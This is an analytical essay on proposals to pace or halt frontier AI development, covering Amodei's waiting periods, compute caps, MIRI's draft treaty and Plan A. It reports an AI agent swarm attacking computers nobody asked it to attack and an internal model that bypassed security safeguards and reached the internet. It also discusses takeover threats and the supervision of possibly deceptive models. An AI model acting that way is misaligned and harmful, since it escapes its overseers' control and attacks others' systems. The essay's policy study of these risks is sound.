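A loose licence would still have some value, because a regulator could reject the worst applicants and require decent security from the rest. Amodei also wants to limit the harm that could result if licences are granted too easily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) approvingly quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm, and that American states should be free to set stricter rules than a federal law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own.

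Licensing also acts late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

### What the companies have proposed

Slowing down early, before anyone can show that a particular model is dangerous, avoids that problem. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies, has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop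 the tools for pacing, but doesn't say how slow the pace should be.

Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of progress, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to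 twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Current models, he wrote, offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical abilities.

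*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation in November. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could use a defined procedure to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Developers would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

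Anthropic's own 14-day trial is much shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then.

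Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the day Amodei's second essay came out.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His first two reasons depend largely on the third. If superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, nobody would enjoy the benefits and it would matter little which country built it. The risk of authoritarian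 states building it first would then be relevant only to whether a stop could last.

Others who oppose a pause like pacing because it can be adjusted. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets governments speed up or slow down depending on how well institutions are coping. But he complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. A slower America would not obviously lose to China, either. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research.

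### How much delay would these measures buy?

Staff at the AI Futures Project have estimated delays using the project's computer model of how AI takes over the work of improving AI. They track two main milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" matches the best humans at AI research, so companies could automate that research fully. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive work and could automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

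Lifland published estimates for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay on 1 December. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had already estimated the effect of capping the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
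| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI | About a year |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not provide the extra year or two he wants. That is a fair criticism of the waiting period, though he also calls for powers to block training and lengthen the wait.

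Waiting periods achieve less than one might expect because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Suppose the new model would make research g times as fast. A wait of w days then costs

delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

days of progress at the new speed. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait costs ten days. If it would double the speed, the wait costs thirty. A waiting period therefore does most when AI is speeding up research most, which is also when pessimists are most worried. The AI Futures Project, which prefers a wait of about nine months, sees a political advantage in this. Anyone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to cost very little.

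The six-week delay to pretraining has even less effect, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low, but even an effect several times larger would be only a week or two.

Some of the assumptions make the measures look more effective. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might be able to improve a model in small steps without ever waiting. The figures for the 14-day wait depend on it staying in place throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

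The estimated delays are also medians of very wide distributions, and the model behind them could be wrong. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result has real value outside the test, which is one part of research. With no pacing, that change alone moved the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a difference of twenty months, which is longer than any delay in the table. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days listed for each.

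### What would a cap on compute involve?

The cap causes the longest delay because it limits research directly. Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job that runs on its chips, classify the job as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute would cut it by more than three quarters. The company could sell the freed compute to customers or use it for safety research, so it would lose less money than if its chips sat idle.

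Auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that they can't define this precisely. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested using competition to help enforce the rules. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from a protected share of safety research, so a company that used that share to improve its models would also give its rivals the improvement.

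A percentage cap also loosens as companies buy more chips. In the model that ronbodkin adapted, compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, 15% of a company's compute in about seventeen months would equal 64% of its compute today, so legislators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same restraint.

A compute cap slows research at once, so much of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. A waiting period before deployment has more effect later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say that, politics aside, they would combine the two. If one proved much easier to enact, they would push for that one.

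### The driver in the fog

Häggström first compared Anthropic to a driver in fog after the September essay. He took Amodei to be proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, and answered, "You need to stop the car!" After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

The comparison is harsh, but it shows that the two sides disagree about how far ahead developers can see. Slowing down only postpones the fall for a driver who can see nothing, but it greatly helps one who can see a little way ahead, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 cuts that distance by more than two thirds, while slowing to 85 cuts it by only about a tenth. Amodei thinks that evaluators and safety research give developers some view of the road. Pessimists think that tests on an opaque model show almost nothing about where the edge is.

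Häggström meant his estimate of twelve weeks, or 84 days, to be generous. He says that six more generations may be a gross overestimate, and he assumes that research makes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock allow for research with older models, and their figure is 37 days, less than half as long. Six waits of 60 days would buy almost a year by Häggström's method, but about four months by Gould and Bostock's model.

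He acknowledges that Amodei would like the whole industry to wait longer. But he objects that Anthropic won't do so unless its rivals do too, and he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

In June, when Amodei's plan centred on blocking unsafe releases, ControlAI's staff objected that governments have to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The November version partly meets this objection, because the government could also block training. It does less to address ControlAI's other concern, the race between countries. ControlAI expects that if democracies banded together to reach superintelligence first, everyone would still cut corners on safety to win, and the losing side would have a reason to attack before the coalition gained a decisive advantage.

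Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, and accepts that it is largely true of today's systems, where safeguards solve most problems in practice. But he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that the same will hold for superintelligence. Lifland thinks very small risks would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would require an international agreement.

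### What could anyone do with a few months?

On the constant-rate model of alignment research used earlier, four extra months add about five percentage points to the chance of success at the most hopeful rate and a third of a point at the least hopeful. But people can use the time for things other than solving alignment. Anthropic's delay to pretraining may have set back its progress towards dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. During the delay, according to The Straits Times, the company moved more staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though we can't tell from the count how serious they were. Better security won't give a model good aims, but it does make theft harder, and theft was one of the two obstacles that Greenblatt thought would defeat any safety case.

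A month's delay may also be worth more late in development than early because researchers would have more capable models to study, which is the reason Shah gave for a later pause. This is one reason to practise with short waits now, as Lifland recommends. A company that has never separated its newest model from its research might struggle to do so in a hurry.

Even the people who produced the one-year estimate don't expect a year to be enough. Larsen and Dean write that it would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to adopt a more durable policy, either the AI Futures Project's Plan A or a long international halt like the one MIRI wants. Lifland would go further and have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined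 to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, since much Chinese progress depends on copying American models and methods. Slower American work would therefore slow China too, but without an agreement America could not wait much longer than a year.

A year may be enough for a treaty if governments already want one. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The compute audits that Larsen and Dean propose could give negotiators a starting point, because a treaty would need similar records. Amodei writes that the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

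## What would a full halt forbid, and what would end it?

A treaty to halt frontier AI would have to specify which training runs are too large, who may own the chips and what research may continue. MIRI's governance team published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban large training runs, restrict AI research and, as a last resort, destroy the hardware of anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Lifland cites the draft as an example of Plan S, the AI Futures Project's name for a complete stop. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that governments would need to revise, but the numbers are specific enough to show what a halt would involve.

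### Which models could developers still train?

Under the draft, a developer could carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without approval. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. Developers could also keep adjusting existing models, using no more than 10²³ FLOP. The draft has a separate limit for these models because companies have already released the weights of many powerful ones, and nobody can take them back.

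| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| One week on 16 H100 chips | about 10²² | No approval needed |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| GPT-4 (2023), by outside estimates | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Illegal |
| The example laboratory's current model | 10²⁷ | Illegal to train again, legal to run |
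| Its planned successor | 10²⁸ | Illegal |

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. They describe the limit as slightly below the compute needed to train models near the state of the art, which is true of efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3. The largest runs of 2025, however, used more than a hundred times as much compute. The laboratory in the earlier example would be asking for ten thousand times the limit. Even PauseAI proposed a limit ten times higher than this one.

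Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They set the limit low because they think one set too high could be disastrous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same compute. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

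For a run in the middle band, a developer would hand over its training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. So the draft includes a licensing regime, but only for models far below the frontier. The coalition could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety evaluations.

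### The limit of sixteen chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters. Owners could still use their chips to run existing models, but would have to switch them off if inspectors couldn't reliably check what the chips were being used for.

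New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because their supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so small clusters pose little danger with today's methods. Larger hidden clusters are more worrying. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. At the same speed per chip, a thousand hidden H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in twelve days, but would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷, the training compute of the example laboratory's current model. A cheat with a cluster that small would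 therefore need much better algorithms to approach the frontier.

### Why the halt has to cover research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a halt, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the laboratory's 10²⁷ model in a little over six years. After about two and a half years, a single chip could do what took sixteen when the halt began. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

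Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute on its own. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, pointed out in 2023 that even 10²⁴ FLOP might eventually be enough for human-level AI. On one estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁴ over thirty years. Nobody knows how to train an AI that efficiently, but the calculation suggests that a compute limit alone might not prevent human-level AI forever.

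The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for training AI across scattered small clusters. Governments could not fund such work, and nobody could teach or publish it if the coalition classed it as prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

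Verifying this would mean tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff between them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are unhappy to propose it.

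Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that algorithmic research is the weak point of any halt because it is much harder to monitor than chips. He adds that each advance makes any chips that inspectors have missed more dangerous. How long a halt could last would depend partly on how quickly secret research progressed.

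### Who would enforce it?

The coalition's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. A technical body below it would set the detailed rules. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft gives both countries all the coalition's data and lets them run their own intelligence operations. This might be the best that two rivals would accept, but it leaves the treaty weakest against the two countries most able to break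 it.

Under the draft's enforcement article, governments would normally start with sanctions, travel bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any member could sabotage a project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. This is Yudkowsky's 2023 airstrike proposal with a legal procedure added. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

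Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country that never signed would have made no such promise, and the coalition might not dare to act against it if it had nuclear weapons. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters. It could still face attack afterwards if it worked on superintelligence.

### Why MIRI rejects the alternatives

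A halt in one country would soon lose its effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. (The AI Futures Project's more recent estimate is about a year.) If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both delays are too short for people who think alignment may take decades.

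Scher and colleagues also reject milder plans. They oppose delaying a pause because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and because each year of delay lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments time to build secret facilities. They oppose licensing because regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either. Better defences against misuse would help, but some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against.

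The other main alternative is a short pause during which AI systems solve alignment. Scher and colleagues concede that a sufficiently cautious version might work, but they call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may not be clever enough, and people would need good reason to believe that any AI doing the work was trustworthy or under control.

They are less firm about how long the halt should last. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. They recommend preparing for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end it early. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify action, so a government doesn't have to share MIRI's estimate of above 90%. A 10% risk is a strong reason to do something drastic, but it favours a halt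 over a less drastic measure only if that measure would leave most of the risk in place.

The same team had compared broader strategies six months earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. MIRI's *Summary* of that work describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI.

In "Light-Touch", governments leave most decisions to the companies, as MIRI thought they were doing in April 2026. MIRI rejects this because it does nothing to stop a company losing control of its AI, and because widely available powerful models would help terrorists. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence first. MIRI expects this to provoke war or sabotage. It also doubts that winning would help, because the United States would not control the system it had built.

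"Threat of Sabotage" is a standoff in which countries attack, or threaten to attack, one another's most advanced AI projects. It might keep AI weak for a while, but governments would have to notice each project in time, and the threats could lead to war. Countries might also build dangerous systems simply to make money.

The remaining option is "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the means to monitor and restrict AI, then probably use them to stop frontier development for a long time. MIRI thinks governments could agree to build these means before they agree to a halt, since it seems hard to object to being able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. A disaster that served as a warning might then trigger a short pause, which would give negotiators time to arrange a lasting one.

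These four options leave out a good deal. An American licensing system or speed limit would be stricter than Light-Touch but need not be a race for dominance. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need much of the same monitoring equipment as a halt, but would use it to supervise further training. MIRI's objections to racing, sabotage and leaving companies alone therefore don't show that a halt is better than closely supervised progress. To show that, MIRI has to rely on its claims about tests and the speed of alignment research.

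### Has the draft already gone out of date?

Scher and colleagues thought their scheme could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it in 2025, but they warned that advances in AI could defeat it. A new kind of AI might need far fewer chips, or an AI might become capable enough to automate much of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections.

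The models of late 2026 probably pose that problem, though by their account the models of August 2025 did not obviously do so. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, and Anthropic has declared that its own threshold for such acceleration has been met. The draft lets owners keep running existing models, and its checks on research are designed on the assumption that only a few thousand people, or perhaps tens of thousands, can do the work. But a laboratory's current model might do some of that work inside a declared data centre, where it would look much like any other permitted use. A halt signed today would probably have to restrict what the strongest existing models may do, or require some of them to be switched off.

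Scher and colleagues wrote that no political will for such a treaty existed. In September 2026, however, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. A day earlier, Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, had written in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot. World leaders are still far from agreeing on a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

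### What would end the halt?

The draft treaty has unlimited duration and lists no conditions for ending it, but Scher and colleagues suggest some in their commentary. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years, and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. In the last of the draft's six suggested stages, the world builds superintelligence safely.

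In its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute asks for broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Yudkowsky has often described a third possibility, in which the world uses the time to enhance human intelligence and the enhanced researchers solve alignment. Others have proposed pauses that end for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving recommends that a single company stop its frontier training, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if no other company follows.

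| Proposal | What would allow training to resume | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | A record of solved problems, agreement on methods, misuse controls and a monitored global project | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Unstated |
| Enhanced researchers | People cleverer than today's experts solve alignment | Unstated |
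| Irving's company pause | Rivals fail to join the pause | The company |

None of the first three includes a test that a regulator could apply now. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 60% of experts or 95%, and someone would have to decide who counts as an expert. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Opinion would have to change a great deal to become a consensus on safety.

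MIRI's own objection to testing also applies to a record of solved problems. During a halt, researchers could work only with existing models and small new ones, and MIRI does not accept that success with a weak system shows what will happen with a superintelligence. Presumably that is why Scher and colleagues also ask for agreement on the methods. To satisfy MIRI, that agreement would have to rest on a theory good enough to predict how a much more capable system would behave.

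Enhanced researchers might be better at finding such a theory, or at spotting the flaw in a wrong one, which MIRI thinks too few people can do today. But children selected or genetically edited as embryos would need more than twenty years to grow up and train, and no one has shown that a treatment can make healthy adults dramatically more intelligent. If the new researchers announced a solution, everyone else would have to decide whether to trust an argument they might not be able to follow.

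Each extra condition for ending the halt is likely to make it last longer. If there are four independent conditions, and each has a 70% chance of being met within thirty years, the chance that all four are met by then is only 24%. Even if researchers had solved alignment, the public could refuse to support ending the halt because of unemployment. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to want time to address problems such as unemployment and concentrated power, so a halt that began because of alignment could continue for other reasons.

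### "Indefinite" means until a condition is met

Hubinger argued in 2023 that people who cannot say what would end a pause really want a stop. The conditions above show that the distinction is less sharp, because most advocates of an indefinite halt can describe when they would end it, even if they can't turn the description into a test. Some campaigners decline to do even this. They argue that developers owe the public a reasonable assurance of safety, and that the public has no obligation to offer them a way to resume work.

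A full halt differs from a conditional pause mainly in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 8% chance that the next model would have hidden harmful aims. A conditional pause that begins only when the risk passes 50% would allow the laboratory to continue, while a full halt that ends only when the risk falls below 0.25% would forbid it. The same is true for any estimate between those two thresholds. A halt therefore requires the laboratory to show that the model is safe, whereas a conditional pause requires people who fear the model to show that it is dangerous.

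A conditional pause can also become a halt once it begins, if the conditions for ending it are demanding enough. Hubinger's final rule would have done this, because it required an understanding of models that nobody yet had. But companies could still have kept training until their models reached the threshold, whereas MIRI wants them to bear the burden of proof from the start.

Even a clear condition would need an institution to judge whether it had been met. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. He thinks green-lighting is harder to arrange between rival countries. Inspectors can count chips without learning how a model works, but to judge whether a new model is safe, they may need its algorithms and other secrets, which the United States and China would be reluctant to share.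 Governments could begin with a halt and design the approval process later, but they might need it sooner than they expected if the halt started to fail after a few years.

### Could a halt become permanent?

In 2023, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite restriction on advanced AI at 10% to 50%. He meant one that would delay the technology's spread by more than ten years and have no predictable end. He thought such a restriction would probably do more harm than good, and that even people who wanted a short pause might get a long one.

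He gave historical examples of pauses that ended and of restrictions that lasted. In 1974, biologists began a voluntary moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but they soon lifted it. The American government also ended its 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. But bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes have lasted, and a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to the 1963 test ban treaty. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months. The suspension became part of a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

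Barnett expected AI to follow the second pattern for two reasons. Nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, so a rule requiring proof could last for decades. And the longer a halt lasted, the more computing power would build up, so governments might extend it for fear that lifting it would cause a sudden jump in AI ability. MIRI's draft restricts chip research and allows limits on chip production, which would make a restart less abrupt but also slower.

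Some of his examples are weaker than they look. The Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium in 1961, and the treaty that followed allowed tests to continue underground. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Human cloning would also be worth far less to an economy than superintelligence, so few governments have had much reason to lift the ban on it.

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, makes this last point more generally in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear that development would never restart to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks it odd to accept huge losses now because future people might make the wrong choice.

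The biologists' return to DNA research supports her, since they soon agreed on safety rules and later created an industry. Nuclear power is better evidence for Barnett. It was already valuable and people knew how to build reactors, yet Germany abandoned it and American capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Those countries could burn coal and gas instead. People under an AI halt would also have a substitute, because they could keep using most existing models, and that might make them less impatient for better ones.

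The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) raises an economic version of Barnett's worry. In it, wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to repeat, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little money or interest. The field has had at least two of these, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and recovered from both. These winters are evidence that a halt could set AI back by a decade or more, but not that it would end AI permanently. Pessimists might welcome a slow restart, because it would give them more time to test each step.

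Grace is probably right that people would still want advanced AI after a long halt, but under MIRI's draft treaty, that would not be enough to end the halt. The United States and China could relax the limits together without any other member's consent, which makes this treaty easier to end than most. But if either refused, the limits would stay, even if the other had excellent evidence that alignment was solved. A government could keep refusing for reasons unrelated to safety, such as expecting to lose a renewed race, and its rival would have to give up its largest clusters to leave the treaty.

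The treaty could instead expire after, say, fifteen years unless both governments renewed it. That would make a permanent halt less likely, but it would let either government end the halt by doing nothing, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. A fixed term would not guarantee that the halt would end, either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

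## Do graded measures capture most of the benefit at a lower cost?

A treaty that might last for decades is justified only if milder measures would leave much more of the danger in place. Critics of a full halt expect a few years of slower, supervised progress to remove most of the risk, because researchers could study strong models and use them for alignment research. Meanwhile, people would still get new medicines and a growing economy. A halt would delay much of this, and it might collapse before anyone had solved alignment.

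The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the fullest version of this case, but Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, still thinks that AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions.

### Rising in stages instead of stopping

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each could take its time on safety without fearing that the other was skimping on it.

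Kokotajlo explained the plan's principles in a July interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Governments would first buy time by preventing any sudden burst of AI-driven AI research. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries could then catch up, so no small group would control the strongest systems. The deal would also be reversible. If it broke down, governments would destroy the data centres built under it, so that nobody could race faster than before.

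In the scenario, capability rises for about five years, until AI outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive work. Countries stop there in the mid-2030s and build superintelligence only in 2040, once they are very confident about alignment. If alignment is still unsolved, they can extend the stop indefinitely. So Plan A may end in a halt too, but with far more capable models than MIRI would allow.

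The plan is to use those models for alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working at a hundred times human speed, might plausibly do it in a few years. Developers would supervise the models closely and rely on being able to notice and correct misbehaviour in systems that capable.

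The economy would still grow quickly. In the scenario, American output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year and pay everyone a dividend.

Verification looks affordable. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The politics are harder. The authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

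Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to a worldwide halt.

### Where the two camps disagree

Supporters of a shutdown and defenders of Plan A compared their proposals in the comments under MIRI's announcement of its draft treaty. One shutdown supporter listed the points on which the two sides seemed to disagree, and a Plan A defender answered each one.

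The defender mainly worried that a deal might not last thirty years, because a country could pull out or a new competitor could appear. The defender's group had run wargames, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and such deals often broke down. This is weak evidence about real governments, and it also counts against Plan A, which needs a deal to survive for ten years. One of Plan A's authors has since guessed that a complete stop would be more fragile than Plan A, because better AI could help build technology that stabilises a deal. The author was not confident, since faster progress could also destabilise a deal.

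They also disagreed about how much supervised models could contribute. People who favour a shutdown tend to share Yudkowsky and Soares's view that any AI able to do the hard part would be too dangerous to trust. The defender thought supervised models could plausibly, though not certainly, do work that matters for survival. If they couldn't, Plan A would fall back on enhancing human intelligence.

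The defender complained that MIRI's treaty has no good exit plan. The supporter replied that the treaty creates an international body that could change the rules and approve new models once developers produced credible safety cases. A more detailed plan would be falsely precise, the supporter argued, because later officials will know more. The defender answered that once the body began approving models, the world would be following Plan A. The treaty also slows safety research on the kinds of models that companies build today, which the defender considered a major drawback.

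This exchange narrowed the dispute. Both sides expect an international body to approve stronger models one day, but they disagree about what evidence it should accept. The defender would accept a case that people can control a model, even if nobody can prove that its aims are good, while MIRI wants alignment solved first.

The two were closer than expected on some other points. The defender agreed that a superintelligence run by China would be worse than an American one but was willing to make concessions to improve the odds of alignment. Both regarded an AI takeover as a catastrophe, even if the AI left humanity a small corner of the universe. The supporter doubted that a shutdown would be much harder to achieve politically than Plan A, since it would be Plan A plus two or three more steps. The defender thought it probably would be a bit harder, but conceded that a shutdown might appeal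 more to people who dislike AI, because Plan A automates much of the economy along the way.

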